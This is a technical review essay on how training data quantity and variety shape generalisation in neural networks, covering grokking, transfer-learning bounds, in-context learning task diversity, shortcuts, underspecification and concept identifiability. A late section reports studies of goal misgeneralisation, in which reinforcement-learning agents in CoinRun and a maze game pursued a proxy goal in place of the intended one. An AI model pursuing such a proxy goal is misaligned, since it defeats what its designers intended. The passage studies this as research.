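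Later studies extended the result to combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on images whose objects had each appeared in training but never together. The frequencies of the separate objects predicted how well the models retrieved these images. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that individual frequencies don't fully explain accuracy. How much more often two concepts occurred together than they would by chance had a correlation of 0.99 with CLIP's accuracy on synthetic images that contained both. Accuracy differed by 18% between common and uncommon combinations. This suggests that a model could do worse on an uncommon combination even if each concept in it is common in the training data.

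### Grokking and critical data size

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A 97-hour clock has 97² = 9,409 possible sums, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn from the sums alone that 5 comes after 4.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) observed that, on tasks like this, a network could fit all its training examples, perform no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then improve to near-perfect accuracy. They named this grokking. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the table for division on a 97-hour clock (modulo 97). Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same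 level. They chose the training settings for this run to emphasise the delay.

Networks take longer to generalise when they have less training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with about 25–30% of the table used for training, removing one more percentage point added 40–50% to the median training time. Going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by between five and eight. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. For one complicated polynomial, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

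Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explain why there should be a minimum amount of data. They use ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 and a network that gives each number k an embedding E_k, adds the two embeddings and passes the total to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. Both equal 14. If the decoder gives the correct answers and never gives the same answer for two different inputs, then

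E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉.

When two training sums have the same total, the embeddings in one must add up to the same point as those in the other, so the four embeddings form a parallelogram. Each such pair of sums adds an equation. With enough equations, the only solution is to space the ten embeddings evenly along a line, in order. The network can then answer a new sum, because the sum's embeddings add up to the same point as those of a training sum with the same total. With fewer equations, many other arrangements also fit the training sums, and most of them put new sums in the wrong place.

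The critical data size is the smallest amount of data that determines this arrangement. Counting equations gives a rough estimate of it. There are ten unknown positions, but shifting or stretching the whole line makes no difference, so eight independent equations are enough. Ignoring order, there are 55 possible sums. A group of k training sums with the same total provides k − 1 independent equations, so a training set provides at most its number of sums minus its number of different totals. A random set of 22 sums covers 13.7 totals on average, which leaves at most 8.3 equations, just above the eight needed. A set of 16 sums leaves fewer than five. This estimate of 22 sums, or 40% of the data, agrees with Liu and colleagues' calculation that the arrangement becomes determined at around 40%. The networks they trained also began to form it at about that point.

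Liu and colleagues also derive the delay. They model the embeddings as gradually forming a line under a simplified loss that penalises every broken parallelogram. The slowest part of this movement has a rate of zero below the critical data size and a small positive rate just above it, which rises with more data. Training time is inversely proportional to this rate, so it becomes very long near the threshold. The predicted times matched real networks only in their general trend. The theory leaves out the decoder's own learning and covers plain addition, whereas in modular addition the embeddings form a circle. They also found that better training settings can remove the delay.

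In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured the transition from memorising to generalising in a one-layer transformer trained to add on a 113-hour clock. The network memorised its training sums within about 500 steps, however many there were. With 1,000 or 1,500 sums, its accuracy on new sums stayed below 50%. At the critical size, it reached 100% after about 3,500 steps. With plenty of data it took only about 500 steps, so there was no delay between memorising and generalising. Their example of grokking used 2,000 sums, about 16% of the 12,769 in the full addition table.

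The threshold depends on the task, the network and how it is trained. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used 20% of the table for a 97-hour clock and reports that the delay before generalisation vanishes with larger shares. But in *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) saw no generalisation at 25% or below with their set-up.

Singh and colleagues then used a second network to help a model generalise from less data than their threshold. They trained a teacher on 35% of the sums for a 113-hour clock until it generalised. They then trained a student on a 107-hour clock, using the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a method known as distillation. The student generalised quickly from 20% of its sums, while a network trained on the same data without the teacher had still not generalised after 30,000 iterations. Distillation also worked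 without weight decay and while the weights were growing, which is evidence against theories that explain grokking by shrinking weights.

Using a teacher increased the total amount of data. The teacher had learned from about 4,470 sums and the student had about 2,290 of its own, whereas a network trained alone on the 107-hour clock needed about 3,430. But the teacher's sums came from a related task, so the method could help when data on the target task are scarce and data on a similar one are plentiful. Clocks with 107 and 113 hours are very similar tasks, though, and the experiment doesn't show how similar two tasks must be for the method to help.

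### How the patterns fit together

A sudden transition is most likely when a single rule produces all the answers and the examples constrain one another, as they do in addition. Facts about unrelated people follow no such rule, so knowing who one person's mother is doesn't help identify another's. Ordinary language tasks fall in between. Zhu and colleagues produced grokking on film reviews by starting the network with weights ten times their usual size, and after about 350,000 steps its accuracy jumped from chance to 87%. But the final accuracy rose gradually as they added reviews. On restaurant and business reviews, cutting the data by 90% lowered performance by only about 5%.

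Logarithmic gains are averages over many concepts, and could hide sudden transitions in individual ones. Suppose a model learns each concept all at once when its count in the training data passes some threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100,000. The model would know a quarter of the concepts that occur 100 times, half of those that occur 1,000 times and three quarters of those that occur 10,000 times. Average accuracy would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in occurrences, although no single concept improved gradually. Udandarao and colleagues' averages are consistent with both this pattern and gradual learning of every concept.

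Merullo and colleagues' threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences depends partly on their choice of 0.9 as the pass mark. A gradually rising curve can also cross 0.9, so the threshold doesn't imply a jump at that point. A transition may still occur during training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on simple true and false statements. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction.

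The effect of model size also differs between studies. The larger OLMo model needed fewer co-occurrences than the smaller one, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, larger networks needed more data. Those networks had one or a few layers and unusually large starting weights, so the OLMo result probably applies better to ordinary language models.

The maker of the cow app would need its own experiment to find out how many photographs of cows on beaches to collect. It could train on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 of them and test each version on new beach photographs. If accuracy rises by the same amount each time, every further gain of that size will require about three times as many photographs as the last. If accuracy on new photographs stays at chance while training accuracy is perfect, there are either too few photographs or too few training steps. The company would have to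 keep training to find out which, and Power and colleagues' network needed about a thousand times as many steps to generalise as to memorise.

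## How varied the training data must be

What a network learns from a given number of cow photographs can depend heavily on whether they show a single herd in one field or a thousand herds on farms, beaches and mountains. The tasks can vary as well as the pictures. A task is one function from inputs to answers, such as telling whether a photograph shows a cow or estimating the animal's weight. Task diversity is how many different tasks the training data contain and how widely they are spread. It largely determines whether a representation learned on some tasks will also work for others.

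### One representation for many tasks

In *Learning Internal Representations*, Baxter (1994) argued that a single task usually contains too little information for a learner to find a good representation. For example, the most extreme representation for recognising a handwritten "1" outputs yes for every image of a 1 and no for everything else. A learner with this representation needs only one labelled example to finish the task, but the representation is useless for recognising a 2 or a Japanese character. Finding a good representation of characters requires information from many character tasks together. Baxter proved that, under certain circumstances, learning one representation for n tasks divides the number of examples needed per task by n.

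Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, write each task as a shared representation h followed by a simple function f of its own. The representation comes from a class H and the task functions from a class F. C(H) and C(F) measure how complex these classes are, for example by their VC dimension. The learner first fits h and all the task functions to n examples from each of t tasks. It then keeps h and fits only a new task function to m examples of a new task. Apart from constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is at most

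(1/ν)·√((C(H) + t·C(F)) / nt) + √(C(F)/m),

where ν measures the diversity of the training tasks. Learning the representation therefore takes about C(H) + t·C(F) examples in total, and the new task then takes about C(F).

Suppose C(H) is 1,000,000, C(F) is 500 and there are 1,000 training tasks. The training tasks need 1.5 million examples in total, or 1,500 each, and the new task needs about 500. A task learned alone would need about 1,000,500. These figures don't account for the accuracy required. Because of the square roots, halving the error takes four times as many examples.

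In some cases the theorem guarantees less than this calculation suggests. If the inputs are lists of d numbers and everything is linear, learning a task on its own takes only on the order of d examples, because the task amounts to d weights. With r shared features, the new task takes on the order of r examples. But the theorem for this case also requires at least on the order of d examples of every training task, which is already enough to learn each of them alone, so the saving it proves is on the new task.

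Like the earlier sample-size guarantees, the bound assumes that the learner can find the best fit and that the distribution of inputs stays the same, in this case across all the tasks.

### When training tasks are diverse

The diversity condition compares the true representation h with any alternative h′ in the class. Suppose a learner has to use h′ but may put the best possible task function on top of it. Let d_train(h′) be the extra loss this causes on average over the training tasks, and d_new(h′) the extra loss on whichever new task suffers most. The training tasks are diverse if, for some ν > 0 and a small allowance ε,

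d_new(h′) ≤ d_train(h′)/ν + ε

for every h′. In other words, a representation can't do well on the training tasks and badly on a new one.

For an example where this fails, suppose the right representation of a farm animal has two uncorrelated features, body size z₁ and coat brightness z₂, each with mean zero and variance one. A company trains a network to estimate each animal's weight, its daily feed and the floor space it needs, all of which are multiples of z₁. Let h′ consist of body size and the brightness of the sky, which is uncorrelated with both features of the animal. Because h′ includes z₁, all three answers can be computed exactly from it, so d_train(h′) = 0.

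The company then wants to estimate coat brightness. Nothing in h′ correlates with z₂, so the best linear prediction is always zero, and the mean squared error is 1. With no allowance, the condition would require 1 ≤ 0/ν, which no ν satisfies. Adding more photographs wouldn't help, and neither would adding a hundred tasks that depend only on size. The trained network might happen to keep coat brightness, but doing so wouldn't lower the training loss any more than keeping information about the sky would.

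When the training tasks are linear, each one is a vector of weights on the two features. Multiplying each vector by its transpose and averaging the results gives a 2 × 2 matrix, and ν is proportional to that matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

| Training tasks | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All use size only | 0 |
| Half use size, half use coat | 0.5 |
| 99% use size, 1% use coat | 0.01 |
| Two equally common mixtures of size and coat, 12 degrees apart | 0.01 |

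The last row doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so a thousand nearly identical tasks help little. When ν falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the first term of the bound becomes 50 times larger, and offsetting that takes 2,500 times as many examples. The bound is probably pessimistic here, because when the share of tasks that use the coat falls from half to 1%, the number of examples with information about it falls only by a factor of 50.

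### Non-linear task functions

With linear task functions, diversity requires at least as many training tasks as there are features. Non-linear functions can require far more. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, consider tasks of the form f(z) = ReLU(w·z − 1 + γ), where γ is small and the features z and weights w each have length at most 1. The output is zero unless z points in almost the same direction as w. Each task therefore gives information about only a small patch of the feature space, so covering the whole space takes a great many tasks.

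In the worst case, the number of training tasks must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵈ, where d is the number of features. 2ᵈ is about a million for 20 features and about 10¹⁵ for 50. With too few tasks, a representation can be perfect on all of them and still have a squared error of γ²/8 on a new task, where γ is the new task's largest possible output. The proof assumes the least favourable new task and distribution of inputs.

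Xu and Tewari show that if the training tasks are linear and diverse, the representation also works for a more complicated new task that needs several further layers. The first of these layers computes linear functions of the features, and the training tasks have ensured that the representation supports all such functions.

A single classification problem can also count as many tasks, because recognizing each class is a separate task. This may help explain why networks trained only on ImageNet work so well as a starting point for other problems. In simulations, Xu and Tewari trained networks on one regression problem with several outputs and kept the number of examples times the number of outputs at 4,000. Error on a new task fell as the number of outputs rose, even though each output then had fewer examples. When the training outputs were non-linear functions of the representation, pretraining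 had no significant benefit, and with two or three non-linear layers it seemed to do some harm.

### Tasks learned from the prompt

Transformers can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights (in-context learning). *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested how many training tasks this takes. Each task is a vector w of eight numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs of an input x and an answer y = w·x plus some noise, and the model has to predict each answer from the pairs before it. The researchers drew M task vectors at random, trained the model only on those, and then tested it on newly drawn ones.

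Two statistical methods serve as baselines for the transformer. The first uses the M training tasks themselves, averaging them with more weight on those that fit the examples in the prompt. No method does better on the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, estimates w directly from the examples and is the best possible method for freshly drawn tasks.

A case with one input number shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the training tasks have slopes 1 and 3, the new task has slope 5, and the noise has variance 0.25 but happens to be zero in every example. After the example x = 1, y = 5, the method that averages known tasks puts nearly all its weight on slope 3, since 3 is closer to 5 than 1 is. Its estimate stays at 3 however many examples follow. Ridge regression estimates 5/1.25 = 4 after one such example and 50/10.25 ≈ 4.9 after ten.

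With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed much like the method that averages known tasks, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences from the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, more sequences brought the model's predictions closer to ridge regression, but just below it, they moved the predictions further away and made the model worse at new tasks.

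A model above the threshold doesn't minimise its training loss, because averaging over the known tasks would score better on the training tasks. Its success on new tasks therefore depends on an inductive bias towards the general rule. Limited memory doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the transformer also beat a version of the averaging method that knew the training tasks only approximately, even when the researchers chose the best level of approximation.

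A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Trained on fewer tasks than that, it first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it as training continued. Quadrupling the training time didn't shift the threshold. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold. Weight decay lowered the larger model's threshold but also worsened its performance.

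The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the task vectors, from about 16,000 for vectors of 8 numbers to 65,000 for vectors of 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of vectors needed to cover all possible tasks closely, which rises exponentially with their length. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, so these numbers don't translate into a requirement for language models.

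### How far apart the tasks must be

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same bell-shaped distribution, so the training tasks were few but lay in every direction. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead restricted the directions. Their task vectors have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, usually in ten dimensions. Training used only the vectors in a cap of the sphere, within an angle φ of a fixed pole. The cap covers half the sphere at φ = 90 degrees and all of it at φ = 180 degrees. The researchers trained a model for every 15 degrees of φ and tested each one on vectors from narrow bands running from one pole to the other.

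Below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120 degrees, they did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees with different numbers of dimensions and with 2, 3 or 10 layers, but it depended on the kind of task.

| Tasks | Approximate threshold for φ |
|---|---|
| Linear regression without noise | 120° |
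| Linear regression with noise | 135° |
| Classification | 135° |
| Small non-linear networks, all weights drawn from one sphere | 60° |
| Small non-linear networks, each layer's weights drawn from its own sphere | 135° |

The angle runs from the pole to the edge of the cap, not between two tasks, so any cap wider than 90 degrees already contains pairs of opposite tasks. A cap of 120 degrees misses a quarter of the sphere in three dimensions, but only about 6% in ten, where most of the surface lies near the equator. Still, the missing tasks are the ones least like the centre of the training set, and a method that assumed every task came from the cap would never give the right answer for them.

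When the prompt contained few examples, specialised models trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees did beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, on tasks from their own caps. Their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers, so they needed fewer examples.

How well a model handles new tasks depends on both the number of training tasks and how widely they are spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps of a sphere that varied in width. With too few tasks, models failed on new ones even inside the cap. With more tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded inside it but failed outside. They handled the whole sphere only if there were many tasks and the cap was wide, though more of one could partly make up for a shortage of the other.

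### Matching the training tasks to later ones

The tasks in a cap are evenly spread, but real training data contain much more of some kinds of task than others. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derive the error for any such imbalance in a simplified transformer with linear attention. They describe the training tasks and the test tasks by how much the task vectors in each set vary in each direction. Part of the error depends on how well the two patterns match.

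A rough version of their measure divides the test variance in each direction by the training variance and averages the results. Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.9 in size and 0.1 in coat brightness. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If the test variances are the other way round, it is about 9.5, nearly all of it from coat brightness, which the training tasks hardly covered. If the test tasks vary only in size, with variance 2, it is about 0.53. So the model does better on tasks that use only the direction with the most training variance than on new tasks drawn from the training distribution. Letey and colleagues prove this for the exact measure, provided there are enough training sequences. The exact measure also accounts for noise, prompt length and the number of training tasks.

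Training on more tasks doesn't always reduce this model's error. The error falls steadily as the number of different training tasks grows if the test tasks match them well, but if the match is poor, it can fall and then rise, or rise throughout. Additional tasks from the same unbalanced source presumably let the model specialise further in that source.

With few training tasks, training on a distribution somewhat more concentrated on the main directions than the one the model will be used on can give a lower error, because the model learns those directions well instead of learning all of them badly. The advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration does harm.

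The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention on tasks in 20 dimensions. Their exact measure ranked its errors across test distributions almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The simple ratio above did nearly as well, at 0.96.

### Tasks between the training tasks

A new task may combine directions that training tasks used only separately. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this using groups of tasks, where each group occupies its own subspace (a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane). The subspaces share some directions and are otherwise at right angles to one another. Together they span a larger space, which contains every sum of vectors from the different groups.

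Suppose every training task uses either size and weight or size and coat brightness. A task that uses both weight and coat brightness cannot appear in training. Kwon and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with linear attention can still learn it from the prompt, because it lies in the span of the training tasks. For a task outside that span, the error grows with the angle between it and the training tasks.

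Because the prediction in this model is a linear function of the task vector, the average squared loss depends only on averages of products of the vector's entries. Those averages are the same whether weight and coat brightness appear in separate tasks or vary independently within the same tasks. A model trained only on the separate tasks therefore handles the combination as if it had been trained on it.

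The span can't explain the threshold near 120 degrees. The vectors in even a 15-degree cap span all ten dimensions, yet transformers trained on it fail on the rest of the sphere. One difference is that Kwon and colleagues use distributions centred on zero, so every task is as likely as its opposite, while a narrow cap contains no opposites. The training tasks seem to need to span the whole space, but an ordinary transformer also needs them to be spread widely enough within it.

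Variety can also speed up training. In-context learning often begins with a long plateau in which the loss barely falls. Kwon and colleagues show that in their model the length of this plateau depends mainly on how many directions the tasks share. Drawing tasks from overlapping groups makes the plateau shorter than drawing them from the whole span at once. Once the model has learned the shared directions, it learns the others quickly. They saw the same speed-up in a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture.

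### New combinations of visual concepts

Photographs combine concepts too, such as an animal and a background. Ten kinds of animal and ten backgrounds make 100 combinations, but a collection of millions of pictures can contain only a few of them. Uselis and colleagues (2025) found that generalising to new combinations depends more on the share of combinations the training data cover than on the number of images. They also found that a few combinations can be enough if the representation is additive.

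In an additive representation, the activations for an animal a on a background b are the sum of one vector for the animal and one for the background, h(a, b) = u_a + v_b. A cow on a beach then follows from three other combinations:

h(cow, beach) = h(cow, grass) + h(horse, beach) − h(horse, grass).

The same parallelogram appears when a network learns addition. If the training data show all ten animals on grass and cows on all ten backgrounds, they cover 19 of the 100 combinations, and the formula gives the activations for the other 81. Without additive structure, the activations for cows and for horses don't constrain those for a new pairing, and the network might need examples of all 100.

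The 19 combinations must also be connected through a chain of shared animals or backgrounds. If some animals appear only on grass and others only on beaches, nothing connects the two groups, and the formula can't be applied across them. Adding photographs of one kind of animal in both places would connect them, which no number of photographs of the existing combinations could do.

Training still has to produce the additive structure, though, so an engineer would be unwise to collect only the minimum.

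### When variety comes too late or does not help

Too little variety in the training data can leave a network with good features that it uses badly. The waterbird classifier's last layer, for example, gave too much weight to the background, and retraining that layer on a small balanced set of pictures fixed it. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of language models, low diversity damaged the features themselves, so retraining the last layer didn't repair the model. For a company with a faulty cow app, a few hundred varied photographs might be enough to fix the first problem, but the second would require training the whole network again on more varied data.

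Adding tasks isn't a reliable remedy either. In a 2026 study, researchers trained models on maps of cities, then introduced new cities through different tasks and checked whether the models placed them in the same internal map as the old ones. With some tasks, the models did not. A model can therefore learn to answer questions about a new city without connecting it to what it already represents about the others, depending on which tasks supply the new examples.

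## When the data cannot tell two concepts apart

Suppose every cow in the company's 10,000 photographs stood on grass, and no other photograph contained any grass. A second company that wanted a grass detector could then use the same photographs with the same labels. Every setting of the weights would have the same loss for both companies, so the gradients would also be the same, and with the same random seed both companies would end up with the same network. Adding ten million more photographs of this kind would not help, because "cow" and "grass" would still predict the labels equally well, and the data would not change their relative probability.

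Suppose the two concepts disagree on one photograph in a thousand. The chance that m random photographs include no disagreement is 0.999^m, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 photographs. If the concepts disagree on exactly one of the 3,000, a network that detects only grass still gets 2,999 right. Correcting the last error barely lowers the average loss, and a large network can correct it by memorising that one photograph, just as networks can memorise random labels.

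### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but fails in conditions where the intended concept would still work. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect information missing from the rest of the image, such as what the doctor learned by examining the patient. If so, the most accurate classifier on the training distribution has to use the ink, and more data from the same clinics would only strengthen the shortcut.

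The cow app has a different problem. A clearly visible cow is enough to determine the label, so a network that ignored the grass could score just as well in training. But too few of the photographs show a cow without grass or grass without a cow.

Larger models trained on far more images still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models of the time frequently relied on them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such models often answer based on the background an object usually appears against, and tests a remedy on several small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B. Both studies deliberately look for shortcuts, so they don't show how often shortcuts cause errors in ordinary use.

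### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, just as the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions. These models may behave very differently on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by the share of the hypothesis class that such models occupy.

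D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted images. They also trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. These differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

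A recent speech model behaves in the same way. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, six times on 460 hours of clean recordings. Each run started from the same weights but used a different seed, which affected little more than the order of the recordings and some random noise during training. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error on the first test had the highest on the second.

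More data of the same kind didn't help. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech increased the variation between seeds by 37%. Going to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced but didn't eliminate the variation. It's unclear from the experiments whether the variety or the extra hours made the difference.

Scale may remove some of this variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. But this measure averages over tokens, and the models were less consistent on rare tokens than on common ones, so two models can agree on nearly all text and still differ on the unusual cases that separate one concept from another.

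### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the agent may learn the wrong one and pursue it competently in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

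"Get the coin", "move right" and "reach the end wall" all fit the training levels. One part of the agent chose actions, and another estimated how much reward was still to come. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the reward estimates were highest just before the wall. From the same levels, the first part had learned to move right and the second had learned to expect reward for reaching the end wall, so neither had learned a rule about the coin.

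An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the two goals don't match perfectly in training. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

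### Identifiability

A concept is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as measuring size in inches instead of centimetres. Even an unlimited number of unlabelled photographs is generally not enough on its own to make hidden factors identifiable.

Suppose two hidden factors, body size z₁ and coat brightness z₂, generate photographs of animals. They are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

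u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The factors u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as z₁ and z₂. One can calculate z₁ and z₂ from u and v, so a generator that starts from u and v can produce exactly the same photographs with the same frequencies. Since u is high for large, pale animals and v is high for large, dark ones, no collection of photographs can be used to determine whether the factors are these two or size and brightness.

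Further assumptions can make it possible to tell the concepts apart. If the observations are linear mixtures of independent factors, and at most one factor is normally distributed, the data determine the factors up to order and scale. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the map from factors to observations can be any non-linear function, other sets of independent factors always fit the data equally well.

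### Recovering chosen concepts from varied datasets

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove that n + 2 datasets are typically enough to identify n chosen concepts. They treat each observation as a function of hidden numbers, and a concept's value as a weighted sum of those numbers. One dataset is unfiltered, and each of the others is filtered for particular values of one or more concepts. If 1,000 hidden numbers generate the data and only 5 concepts matter, 7 datasets are typically enough, compared with about 1,000 for recovering all the hidden numbers. The theorem assumes that the learner knows each dataset's distribution exactly, so each dataset may have to be very large.

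A case with two concepts, size s and brightness t, needs four datasets. Besides the unfiltered photographs, let there be one set selected for large animals (s near 1), one for pale animals (t near 1) and one for small, dark animals (s and t near −1). A classifier trained to distinguish a filtered set from the unfiltered one can estimate how much more common each photograph is in the filtered set. Apart from constants, the logarithms of these ratios are

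- large: −(s − 1)²/2σ²
- pale: −(t − 1)²/2σ²
- small and dark: −(s + 1)²/2σ² − (t + 1)²/2σ²

where σ measures how imprecise the selection was. The first ratio depends only on how far s is from 1, so it can't distinguish an animal that is too large from one that is too small. Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the squares and leaves 2(s + t)/σ², which does depend on the direction.

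The theorem rests on several assumptions, and real text doesn't meet all of them:

- The function f must be differentiable, and two different settings of the hidden numbers must never produce the same observation. Text consists of separate symbols, and "Nice work" can be praise or sarcasm.
- The selection noise must follow a bell curve with the same spread in every dataset. A cattle forum resembles a filtered dataset, but nobody selected its posts in this way.
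- The concepts must be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others.
- The datasets must select for sufficiently different combinations and values of the concepts. For every pair of concepts, some dataset must select for the first and not the second. The web probably contains such collections for many pairs. It would be hard to find one selected for statements that are true, whether or not people believe them.

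Filtering also changes only how common each photograph is, so if the unfiltered collection has no photograph of a cow on a beach, none of the filtered sets will have one.

Rajendran and colleagues say that the training data of powerful language models are diverse enough to essentially meet their core assumptions, but they don't test this. In direct tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, their method recovered the concepts well. They also edited a language model's activations to make its answers more truthful, which raised accuracy from 25.7% to 29.5%. This experiment doesn't test their theorem, because it assumed that the model already represented truthfulness linearly.

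### What next-token prediction recovers

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, study language models trained in the ordinary way, without filtered datasets. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as topic and tense, generate both the context x and the next token. Under certain conditions, the model's final activations f(x) are then approximately

f(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the log-probability, given the context, of every possible combination of concept values, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. The table lists the conditions.

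| Condition | Does real text meet it? |
|---|---|
| Concepts take separate values | Plausible for tense, less so for politeness |
| Given the concepts, the next token doesn't depend on the exact earlier words | Not when a text repeats a name, unless the concepts include the wording itself |
| Unlimited data, a flexible enough model and perfect training | Only approximately |
| Enough tokens have output vectors that differ in independent directions | Almost certainly |
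| The context and next token together nearly determine every concept | Not for irony or unstated intentions |
| Exchanging one of these tokens for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, with or without the context | Plausible for "the" and "of", doubtful for thousands of tokens |

The last condition is the hardest to accept, because a model with 4,096 activations needs 4,097 such tokens, and many of them would have to be words that are quite informative about the topic. The condition also weakens the result. The entries of A depend on how much the concepts' probabilities differ from token to token, so making those differences small shrinks A·ℓ(x) along with the error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that A·ℓ(x) stays larger than the error.

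Recovery "up to a linear map" also doesn't mean one can read off each concept. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, so 4,096 activations can't separately determine the log-probability of every combination. A follow-up paper, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), expresses the activations as a mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts, a much shorter list. The mixture can still be separated in many ways. The researchers choose among them by assuming that only a few concepts are active at once, but they acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit equally well in practice.

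The experiments in *I Predict Therefore I Am* test the theorem only indirectly. For each of 27 binary concepts, the researchers measured how activations changed when only that concept changed, then compared that change with the weights of a linear classifier for the concept. Each classifier's weights aligned with the change for its own concept and much less with the changes for the others. This is weak support for the theorem, because the classifiers were fitted to the same examples and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of activations are usually close to perpendicular.

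Even if every condition held, the theorem wouldn't guarantee separate directions for two concepts that always had the same value in the training text. Their probabilities would be equal in every context, so the activations could represent both along a single direction.

### Breaking a tie

The most direct remedy is to add examples that fit one concept but not the other. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in Langosco and colleagues' agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coin over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed in a region around the top right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on the cheese's location until that region was quite large.

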